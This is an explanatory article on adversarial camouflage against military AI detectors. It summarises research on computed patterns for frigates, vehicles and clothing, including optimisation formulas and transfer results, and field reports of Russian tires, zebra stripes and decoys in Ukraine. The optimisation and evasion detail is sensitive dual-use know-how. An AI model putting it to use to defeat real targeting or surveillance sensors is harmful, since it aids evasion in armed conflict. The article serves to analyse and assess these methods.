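In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues, most of them from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, trained a neural network to tell military ships from civilian ones. They then used a second network to generate patterns that made the first classify a frigate as civilian. The patterns were meant to mislead observers rather than hide the ship, like the dazzle paint that navies tried in both world wars to make a ship's speed and heading hard to judge.

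Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues describe the method in detail in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020). They collected photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts, converted them to grayscale and trained seven classifiers. They trained three to separate military from civilian ships, using 93,000 photographs, and the other four only to separate frigates from cruise ships, using 3,600. All seven used a standard design called ResNet, with 18 to 101 layers, and none made more than three errors on 191 test photographs.

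Next, the team hand-marked an area of the ship in each of 500 frigate photographs. The pattern-drawing network, or generator, filled this area with a pattern at 90% opacity, with blurred edges, to imitate paint. A classifier scored the result, and the team used the gradient of the score to adjust the generator's weights so that its next pattern would raise the "civilian" score. In most pairs of this kind, called generative adversarial networks, both networks keep learning, but here the classifier stayed fixed.

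To test whether any odd marking would fool the classifiers, the team also filled the same area with pieces of cruise ships, and then with a checkerboard. Every classifier still labeled the frigates military with high confidence.

Løkken and colleagues tested the computed patterns on only six photographs. A pattern designed against the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier fooled that classifier on five of them. It fooled a 34-layer classifier with the same training data on one. It had no effect on the three classifiers trained on the larger collection, even though one of them also had 18 layers. A pattern designed against the 18-layer military-and-civilian classifier fooled the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier on one photograph, possibly because the larger collection included the smaller one. With only six photographs, a pattern that failed on all of them could still have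 a true success rate of up to 39% (at 95% confidence), and the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive.

They then trained a generator against four classifiers at once, with the more modest aim of lowering each one's confidence in "military" below 25%. Each classifier labeled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. One pattern can therefore disturb several classifiers, but because the generator was trained on these same four, the result is no evidence that it would work against an unknown classifier.

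Løkken, Brattli and colleagues had earlier tested degraded versions of the patterns in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*. The more a pattern was degraded, the less it fooled the classifier. The patterns withstood noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. At sea, haze reduces contrast and distance reduces resolution, so a painted frigate would often be seen in the conditions where its pattern works worst. Training the generator on degraded patterns seemed to help.

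### A pattern for every side of a vehicle

A flat patch faces one way, so it appears to narrow and then passes out of view as a drone flies around the vehicle. A pattern covering the whole vehicle always has some part facing the camera. Researchers designing such a pattern need to know how each part of it will look from every direction, so they optimize it on a 3D computer model of the vehicle.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, start with a mesh, which is a surface made of small polygons, and a flat picture called a texture, which software wraps around it. At each training step they compose an image x:

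x = m · R(p, l, M, T) + (1 − m) · b

Here b is a background scene, M the mesh, T the texture, p the camera's position and l the light. R is the renderer, which computes how the wrapped vehicle would look, and m is a mask that equals 1 on the vehicle's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The detector takes x as input, and the attacker uses the gradient of its output to improve the texture, much as with a patch.

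The gradient first has to pass back through the renderer, but an ordinary renderer blocks it. A pixel at the edge of the car shows either car or background, so a tiny change to the scene usually leaves the pixel unchanged and occasionally switches it from one to the other. The team's renderer blends car and background at the edges, so colors change smoothly and the gradient exists everywhere.

The training scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator. They combine 60 places, four lighting conditions, eight distances from 5 to 40 meters, six camera angles from level to 50 degrees above, and 36 directions around the vehicle. That makes more than 400,000 possible combinations.

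Each view shows only part of the vehicle, which causes two problems. The penalty that keeps the pattern smooth acts on the whole texture, so it gradually wipes out the pattern on the side facing away from the camera. Liu and colleagues therefore freeze the hidden parts at each step. The pattern also tends to depend on a few effective spots, often at the front and rear, with little contribution from the sides. They blot out random blocks of the texture during training so that the remaining areas must fool the detector without them. The success rate in simulation against the detectors used in the design fell by about 10 points without the freezing and by about 7 without the blotting.

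Liu and colleagues computed their pattern against four detectors at once to help it work against others. But the detectors' gradients can conflict. If one detector would miss the car when its door gets darker and another when the door gets brighter, their gradients cancel out and the door stays the same. The team therefore divided the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and, within each square, converted the conflicting gradients into independent directions of equal strength before combining them. When they treated the texture as a single piece instead, the success rate against the four detectors fell from 76.8% to 62.9%.

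For the physical test, they printed the pattern on matte film and covered a 1:18 scale model vehicle with it. They counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in detecting the vehicle fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four used in the design | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks, which build up a picture from local patterns | 82.08% | 72.76% |
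| Other transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The drop of 9 to 11 points between simulation and scale model is much smaller than the one RAND saw in the desert. Oddly, the detectors used to design the camouflage were the hardest to fool. This may be because the team picked four that were as different from one another as possible, which probably left it with some that were hard to fool.

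An average success rate can conceal a bad angle, from which a drone could still track the vehicle. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, therefore trained their pattern hardest on the views where it failed. Instead of the average loss, they reduced this quantity:

J = τ · log Σ exp(Lᵢ / τ)

Lᵢ is the attacker's loss in view i, which is high when the detector finds the car, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Suppose the loss is 0 in nine views and 5 in the tenth. In a plain average, the tenth view has 10% of the influence on the next change to the pattern. In this formula it has 94%, because exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1. The optimization therefore works almost entirely on the tenth view until its loss is no longer much higher than the others.

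Lou and colleagues printed their pattern on stickers, applied them to a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, and took about 1,200 photographs in strong, normal and low light. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false boxes. The detector YOLOv3 scored 0.913 on the plain car and 0.284 on the camouflaged one. The pattern worked best in normal light (0.185) and worst in low light (0.364).

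They had designed the pattern against the same detector, YOLOv3, so the physical test was a white-box attack. The gain over older work is also modest. The paper calls a pattern that scored 0.345 the next best, but its results also list a 2023 pattern, ACTIVE, at 0.328.

The pattern was much less effective against larger detectors. In simulation, it cut YOLOv3's score from 0.525 to 0.023. For the two models that the paper classes as foundation models, the score fell only from 0.899 to 0.742 (DINO) and from 0.939 to 0.675 (GLIP). An army that switched to such a model might undo most of the camouflage's effect without knowing that the camouflage was there.

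### Clothing

A person is harder to camouflage than a car because bodies bend and cloth moves with them. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a shirt and trousers to hide people from reconnaissance drones. They optimized the pattern on moving 3D figures in many poses, at several sizes and from all sides. When they did not vary the size, the success rate in digital tests fell from 93% to 59%.

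How well the clothing worked against other detectors depended on which detector it was designed to fool. A pattern computed against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector in 93.0% of digital tests, and from seven others in 40.3% to 95.6%. A pattern computed against the newer YOLOv8 hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 66.9% of tests, but from YOLOv9 in only 13.6%. In the YOLOv8 case, an older method, UV-Attack, did better on five of the eight detectors, although Yan and colleagues write that their method consistently beat earlier ones.

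The training views also match a drone's view poorly. The simulated camera looked down at between 2 and 18 degrees. A drone flying at 100 meters looks down at 18 degrees when a person is about 300 meters away, and more steeply as it gets closer. In the physical test, a drone filmed one person in the printed clothes from varying distances. The paper charts the success rates against five detectors and describes them as strong, but does not state how high the drone flew.

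Wang, Long and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, wrote *AdvTiles* (2026), which presents a camouflage pattern meant to fool person detectors in general. The pattern is a mosaic made from 76 kinds of small tile in camouflage colors. The optimization adjusted the shapes within each tile and chose which tile went where. Choosing a tile is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. The method therefore computes the gradient from a probability for each tile, and during training these probabilities gradually move toward a single choice of tile for each position.

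In digital tests against YOLOv5, the finished pattern succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for randomly generated camouflage. In the same tests, greater coverage alone raised the success rate of T-SEA, an older patch, from 41.2% as a single patch to 94.6% when Wang and colleagues repeated it over the whole outfit.

The pattern's advantage over random camouflage shrank quickly with distance. At 3 meters, the pattern succeeded 95.9% of the time and random camouflage 16.8%. At 9 meters, the rates were 60.8% and 32.2%. People wearing real clothes with the pattern evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper gives no results for distances at which a military drone would normally fly.

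### Fooling the detector without alerting people

Camouflage for human eyes copies the colors of its surroundings and avoids striking shapes. Patterns optimized only to fool a detector need not do either, and they often look like loud abstract prints. IQT's *the promises and perils of adversarial camouflage*, a post by a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, notes that patches in overhead images may fool detectors but are easy to spot, and questions whether they count as camouflage. The frigates' stripes have the same problem, because a sailor with binoculars would still see a strangely painted warship.

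In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University first trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in the style of their surroundings. They then also rewarded it for fooling a detector, but the two aims conflicted. The generator began to shift the vehicles' colors away from that style, and the team had to add a penalty to hold the colors in place.

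The repainted vehicles still evaded detection very well. On aerial photographs of a New Zealand district at 12.5 centimeters per pixel, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 0.983 to 0.183 when vehicles matched their immediate surroundings, and to 0.275 when they matched something typical of the scene, such as trees or a field. The pictures also fooled language models that accept images, whose accuracy in judging whether a picture contained a vehicle fell from 96.3% to about 11%.

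These figures make the method look better than it is, because the generator draws a new pattern for every photograph, while a real truck would have to keep the same pattern in every frame of a drone's video. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

They also ran a study with people, which is rare in this field. Participants saw the results of three methods and picked the one that best matched the reference area. Participants chose the new method 53.1% of the time for immediate surroundings and 85.3% of the time for typical scenery. But people could still notice a vehicle that matches the reference well. In one example, the generator made cars in a parking lot look like trees, which would probably draw a person's attention.

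Yan and colleagues handled the conflict with two penalties. One grows as the clothing's colors move away from a set of military colors, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban gray. The other keeps the amount of local contrast close to that of ordinary camouflage. Together, the penalties raised a measure of color similarity from 64% to 75%. They say they also aim to deceive human observers, but they report no tests with people.

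Wang and colleagues limited their tiles to camouflage colors, which seems to have had little effect on their success rate. The tiles succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the best of the older patches, which had no color limit, succeeded 97.2% of the time when repeated over the whole outfit. Wang and colleagues describe the clothing as natural-looking but did not test this on people.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organization Fraunhofer, limits the pattern most strictly. It fixes the colors in advance and lets the computer move only 256 points. Each point has a color from the palette, and each pixel takes the color of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. A sharp border between patches would provide no gradient for adjusting the points, so the method blends the neighboring colors slightly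 there.

The Fraunhofer team compared each computed pattern with random patterns in the same colors, which separates the effect of the arrangement from that of the colors. The detector YOLOv10 had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70 on digital figures dressed in random patterns, depending on the colors, and 0.26 to 0.29 on figures dressed in the computed patterns. The computed patterns also lowered the scores of other versions of YOLO, with average drops ranging from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the version.

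When the team recolored a finished pattern with a different palette, it did no better than a random one. A woodland design printed in desert colors would therefore need a new computation. Changing a single color did less harm, but in the worst case the detector still regained 0.17 points. Mud or fading dye might weaken the pattern on a real uniform in the same way.

According to the paper, a person can't tell the computed patterns from ordinary ones of the same type. This would keep a soldier's uniform from looking suspicious, but it would not make the soldier harder to see, and the designers explicitly claim no physical stealth. They cite research by Van der Burg and colleagues in which detectors such as YOLO matched human observers fairly well in judging camouflage, though the two differed at close range. If that also holds for computed patterns, the conflict may be milder than the loud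 prints suggest. Testing this would require showing people and detectors the same scenes and recording what each misses.

### How close the tests came to the battlefield

The frigate patterns in the 2020 studies and the Fraunhofer patterns exist only in digital pictures. Fang and colleagues went slightly further by projecting a few of their edited pictures onto 3D-printed models and photographing the models with a phone, and the detector's confidence clearly fell.

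Liu et al. and Lou et al. used model cars, which makes distances hard to interpret. Lou's camera was 20 to 50 centimeters from a 1:24 model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 meters at full size. That is the view from a neighboring car, not from a drone. Testing a model car in a room also leaves out haze, dust and vibration. Only the clothing was tested at full size, on people.

None of these papers reports a test on a full-size ship or vehicle, or on a fielded military system. Nearly all the detectors were public models, such as versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and many were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Norwegian team trained its own classifiers, but used a standard design and public photographs. A military detector trained on drone footage of tanks might be easier or harder to fool, and tests on public models can't show which.

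One study looked at how camouflage would affect a battle, but it assumed that the camouflage worked. Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* simulated an air attack on an airfield with the wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. It represented the camouflage by lowering the target's recognizability in the software from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, without computing a pattern. Without camouflage, the attackers' reconnaissance drone found the target in one second, and their fighters destroyed it within about 6 minutes without loss. With camouflage, detection took 358 seconds. The drone had to fly within about 3 nautical miles of the target to identify it, and air defenses shot the drone down. The attackers lost four aircraft and gave up after about half an hour.

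## Tires, zebra stripes and decoys in the war in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have disguised real bombers and trucks with old tires and white paint, which are much cruder than computer-designed camouflage. They have also launched large numbers of decoy drones. These tricks are cheap, and some may well confuse AI systems, but the public evidence consists mostly of photographs, expert opinion and claims by the two sides.

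### Tires on the bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that they were tires. The War Zone's September article *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tires on top of the fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tires along their wings.

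Some observers thought the tires were meant to absorb part of the blast from a small drone. The War Zone thought they were more likely meant to confuse missiles, mainly because of the timing. Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly, but the Russians had not responded by using tires. The tires appeared just after 23 August, when Ukraine first fired a version of its Neptune missile that can hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that this missile flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for a target that matches an image loaded beforehand. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match.

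The timing suggests a link, but the new Neptune had a claimed range of only about 250 miles and could not have reached Engels-2 without changes. Ukraine's allies had also forbidden it to fire Storm Shadow, a cruise missile with similar guidance, into Russia. The Russians may have been preparing for a longer-range Neptune, which Ukraine said it planned to use against targets deep in Russia. The War Zone did not rule out another purpose. It also noted that crews have to take the tires off before every flight and put them back afterward, and that tires would feed any fire a small drone started.

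A missile can match its camera's view against a stored picture without using a trained model. In a simplified example, the picture is a grid of 100 cells, each either warm or cool. The missile counts the cells that agree with its camera's view, subtracts the number that differ, and divides by 100. A bare bomber agrees in 90 cells and scores 0.8. If tires change 20 of those cells, 70 agree and 30 differ, and the score falls to 0.4. A missile set to attack only at 0.6 or above would abort. Ukraine could raise the score by loading a recent picture of the bomber with its tires on, but the Russians could lower it again by rearranging the tires.

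A trained model recognizes aircraft using weights learned from many pictures, rather than a stored picture of a particular bomber. It may depend heavily on features such as the long, clean edge of a wing. Tires can disturb those features and make the aircraft too different from the training pictures, or "out of distribution". To fix this, developers normally have to collect new pictures, label them and train the model again. Tires count as an adversarial example only if they were laid to fool a trained model.

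At a public discussion of AI in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when someone puts tires on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation of its earlier theory. Moore's quoted remarks support only the narrower claim that tires can confuse trained computer vision models. They don't establish that tires confuse missiles that match a stored image, or that Russia uses them for that purpose. Moore also didn't name any models or give a failure rate.

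Moore mainly stressed the need to respond quickly. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

### What the June 2025 raid showed about the tires

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of drones at 117. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. By the next morning, The Insider had used satellite images and video to confirm damage to 13: eight Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers, and an An-12 transport. The defense intelligence company Janes (2025) found four destroyed Tu-95s and a destroyed An-12 in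 a radar satellite image of the Olenya base from 3 June.

Some of the planes that Ukrainian drones targeted in Operation Spider's Web had tires on them. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) reviewed four minutes of the SBU's video and noted tires on wings at Olenya, where drones flew at the wings of Tu-95s. At another base, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one with tires on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The video cut out there, so it does not show how badly the drones damaged the planes. SOFX's *Footage from Operation “SpiderWeb” Shows Ukrainian Drones Striking Russian Tu-95s and A-50s* (2025) shows a Tu-22 partly covered with tires as a drone approaches.

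The tires clearly did not keep the drones away. Their value as armor is harder to judge, because the published accounts don't match each destroyed aircraft to a picture of its wings before the attack. A skilled drone pilot could also avoid the tires. Janes describes a drone flying beneath a cruise missile hung under a Tu-95's wing, where tires on top of the wing would not have blocked it.

The raid is much weaker evidence about whether tires fool AI, because people flew the drones by video over Russian mobile networks. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the pilots aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted attack on its own. According to Hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*, the SBU combined AI algorithms with manual control, and a drone that lost its signal could continue along a planned route,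 which does not require recognizing an aircraft, and explode on contact.

The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Ukraine trained some of its algorithms on pictures of Russian aircraft types in Ukrainian museums. If the museum aircraft had no tires on top, bombers covered with tires may have been out of distribution for those algorithms. But a drone's remote pilot could still see the bomber and steer toward it. Testing the effect of the tires on the algorithms would require sending drones without remote pilots against aircraft with and without tires and comparing the results.

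### Zebra stripes on the trucks

The first reports of Russian trucks with zebra stripes date from late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of roughly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. At least some of the trucks may simply have had white paint added over their usual dark green.

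At the time, Ukraine was hunting supply vehicles far behind the front with drones such as the Hornet, a US-designed polystyrene aircraft that costs about $6,000. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprinted France 24 article, describes video after video in which the drone flies over the area, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives into it. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

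Accounts differ on how much the Hornet does on its own. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that it can recognize and select a truck without a connection to its pilot, but that AI's precise role was unclear. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology initiative, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. RFE/RL also describes an attack sequence in which an operator chooses an object, possibly one flagged by AI, and the drone then flies into it by itself.

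The stripes could matter most while the drone is searching. If its detector misses a truck, no red square appears, and an operator watching several drones may never look at that part of the road. Once the operator has chosen a truck, the software only has to keep following it, and bold stripes might make that easier. Newdick also suspects the paint is meant for the search rather than the final dive.

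Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", because the detector's training pictures probably include no striped ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model learns on its own which colors, patterns and textures to associate with a label. In Ukraine, green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles would be obvious features. If the model relies on them, white stripes can weaken its response even though the truck's shape is unchanged. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, calls this dependence on specific features "brittleness".

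This explanation does not require the Russians to know anything about the Hornet's software, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they computed the stripes against a model. That is a reason to doubt that the stripes work, because in the tests on frigates and clothing, a checkerboard and random camouflage did far worse than computed patterns. A bold pattern may be unfamiliar to a model but still not different enough to make it fail.

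Experts have raised several other objections:

- **Thermal cameras.** Branka Marijan of Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation points out in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), also a France 24 reprint, that heat sensors respond to a warm engine, not to visible stripes. If a drone relies mainly on such a sensor, the paint offers very little protection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, adds that the result depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.
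- **Human operators.** Striped trucks are much more conspicuous to people than green ones. Newdick concludes that the paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Humphreys's group wrote in July 2026 that remote operators were still flying the battlefield drones.
- **Hunting for the stripes.** Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the pattern itself, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and any vehicle wearing it must be Russian.

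No one appears to have published measurements of how well the stripes protect trucks. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk says the stripes will not prevent strikes "in any way", but he gives no figures and would have reason to say this even if the stripes helped. A Russian military blogger also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, which is stronger evidence because it goes against his own side's interest. The count of 10,000 Hornets shows that Ukraine kept using the drone after the stripes appeared, but it covers launches rather than hits and does not separate striped trucks from green ones.

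### Retraining on the new appearance

Ukraine can respond by adding pictures of striped trucks to its training data. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. He therefore expected any one pattern to work only briefly. The swirling pattern may already have been such a change, but it appeared so soon after the straight stripes that different units may have just painted their trucks differently.

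The closest measured evidence comes from the Dutch research organization TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The camouflage included branches, nets and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor.

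Overall, the detector's mean average precision fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the detector identifies each vehicle's type and draws a box around it.

To improve the detector without collecting photographs of camouflaged vehicles, the team used an image-editing model, Qwen, to add camouflage to the original 360 photographs. The resulting 1,080 pictures made up a quarter of the retraining data. For comparison, the team retrained another detector on photographs crossed by plain black bars, to measure how much practice with partly hidden vehicles would help on its own.

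| Training pictures | Plain vehicles | Branches | Nets | Multi-spectral covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vehicles only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With AI-edited camouflage added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| The same, after extra training of the editor | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Retraining on the AI-edited pictures raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. This suggests that a military need not wait until it has filmed enough striped trucks to get the thousands of images Humphreys mentioned, since software can make them from a few hundred ordinary photographs. But retraining recovered less than half of the lost performance, and Russia could still gain something during each round of repainting.

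The method also depends on whether the editing model can draw the new camouflage. Qwen drew convincing branches and nets but unconvincing multi-spectral covers, and its pictures of the covers did not help the detector. After the team trained Qwen further on 14 pairs of pictures, the detector's score on these covers rose from 70.9 to 76.5. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Zebra stripes are easy to describe in words, and an editing model could probably draw them without extra training.

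In tests by Stein and colleagues, multi-spectral covers lowered the original detector's score by only about 11 points. These covers mostly change a vehicle's surface, whereas branches and nets break up its outline. Zebra stripes also leave the outline intact, so they may have a similarly small effect. The comparison is rough, because the team had pictures of multi-spectral covers on only four types of vehicle, and white stripes on green may be a more extreme change.

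These figures probably matter less for a drone that attacks any military truck. The test photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, where the vehicles remained clearly visible, and the detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, such as one tank from another. A Hornet views the ground from perhaps 200 meters up and first has to detect the truck.

Retraining can also create false positives. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. De Cubber similarly said that a model trained to find military buses must not learn to find school buses as well. The Dutch detector did no worse on plain military vehicles after retraining, but the test set consisted of pictures of military vehicles, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform on civilian ones.

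Training a separate detector to find the camouflage has a similar weakness. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested this approach on computed patches by digitally adding 24 designs to vehicles in drone photographs. The patches cut a vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found the full set with an average score of 0.68, so the patches were 24% easier to find than vehicles without them.

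But the second detector almost missed two black-and-white patches, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they looked too different from the ten in its training set. Drones trained to find straight zebra stripes might miss trucks with swirls for the same reason, so Ukraine would still need new training pictures whenever the pattern changed.

### Decoys

Unlike tires and stripes, decoys are meant to cause false positives. A decoy may be meant to fool a person, a radar or an AI model, and fooling one is not evidence that it would fool the others.

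In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, the former soldier Édouard Maurin (2026) describes a deception aimed at people. One night in January 2025, he was at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. His unit did not know whether Russian soldiers had taken a certain trench, but it knew that the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin pretended to call for help from the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the trench, along with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner. The Russians had believed the call, and their search revealed that they held the trench.

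Since 2024, Russia has sent decoy drones alongside its armed Shahed drones, including the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which focuses incoming radar waves and reflects them back toward the radar, so that a small, light drone produces a strong echo. The radar measures this echo correctly, and the error occurs when a crew or a computer then classifies the decoy as an armed drone.

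Maurin writes that, according to media reports, decoys made up 50% of the drones in these swarms. The headline of the article he links to, from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, gives a share of about 40%. The share may also vary between attacks.

Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, and with its own decoys to wear down Russian air defenses.

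It is uncertain whether such decoys also fool AI models. Maurin argues that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first encounters it, and he expects a model trained on confirmed examples to recognize it later. Maurin has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

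Painted aircraft are more clearly intended to fool machines that process images. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95s on the ground at Engels-2, near real bombers with tires on top. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower specialist Justin Bronk says the painted aircraft were probably meant to divert Ukrainian drones that recognize aircraft shapes with simple cameras. They might also work against a missile that compares what it sees with a stored image. In the earlier example, a bomber with tires scored 0.4, and the missile needed 0.6 to attack. If a painted outline matched the stored image in 85 of the 100 cells, it would score 0.7, and the missile would attack it.

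A painted outline is less likely to fool an infrared camera, because paint on concrete does not heat up and cool down like a metal aircraft. None of the published accounts describes a missile or drone hitting one. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that simple decoys, such as an inflatable F-35, would not fool advanced algorithms. He thought a good decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

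The evidence on dummy soldiers is even thinner. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November that Russia was using them. The article's summary says only that an AI system "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier, and it calls the AI Russian, apparently in error. A drone pilot looking at a blurry picture could also mistake a dummy for a soldier, so even a wasted munition would not prove that the dummy had fooled a model.

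### Fifty armed drones and fifty decoys

Decoys can help an attacker even when the defender recognizes most of them. Suppose, for example, that 50 armed drones and 50 decoys approach a city. The defenders fire one interceptor at each drone that a filter flags as armed. For simplicity, assume that every interceptor hits its target.

The filter has two settings. The selective one flags 90% of the armed drones and 20% of the decoys. The broad one flags 98% of the armed drones but also 60% of the decoys.

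| | Selective setting | Broad setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed drones flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Decoys flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Interceptors fired | 55 | 79 |
| Armed drones that get through | 5 | 1 |

The broad setting stops four more armed drones and uses 24 more interceptors. With missiles at $500,000 each, that costs an extra $12 million, or $3 million for each additional armed drone stopped. With Stings at $2,500 each, it costs an extra $60,000, or $15,000 for each additional armed drone stopped. With enough Stings, the defenders could skip the filter and fire at all 100 drones for $250,000, half the price of one missile.

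The best setting also depends on how many interceptors the defenders have. If they have only 60, the selective setting still lets 5 armed drones through. The broad setting recognizes more armed drones, but it flags 79 drones in total, and the defenders cannot tell which of those are decoys. If they fire at 60 of the 79 at random, they hit about 37 armed drones on average, and 13 get through.

An attacker can exploit this by changing the decoys. Suppose a new version looks so much like an armed drone that the selective setting flags 60% of the decoys instead of 20%, while still flagging 90% of the armed drones. It now flags 75 drones, 45 of them armed. With 60 interceptors, the defenders hit 36 armed drones on average, and 14 get through instead of 5. Retraining the filter on the new decoys might bring the number that get through back down to 5, until the attacker changed the decoys again.

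## Radar images, intercepted speech and the combining of sensors

Paint and printed patterns change what a camera records, but armies also look for targets with radar and by listening to radio traffic. Blue used all three in RAND's imagined conflict, so Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on radar images and intercepted speech. They argued that an enemy who fools one sensor will probably not fool the others.

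### Why paint does not change a radar image

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite builds a picture of the ground from microwave echoes. It works at night and through clouds and smoke. The radar sends pulses to one side, and the delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse.

An object's distance from the radar does not show where it lies along the flight path. An antenna of length D sending waves of length λ covers a strip about λR/D wide at range R. With a 3-meter antenna, 3-centimeter waves and a range of 10 kilometers, the strip is 100 meters wide, so a tank and a barn 50 meters apart along the flight path would blur together.

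The radar's motion solves this problem. As the radar flies past, its distance to each object changes slightly from pulse to pulse, by an amount that depends on the object's position. For each point on the ground, a computer shifts the echoes to correct for the changing distance to that point, then adds them together. Echoes from that point reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel out. After a flight path of length L, the radar can separate objects about λR/2L apart. In the example, 100 meters of flight gives a resolution of 1.5 meters.

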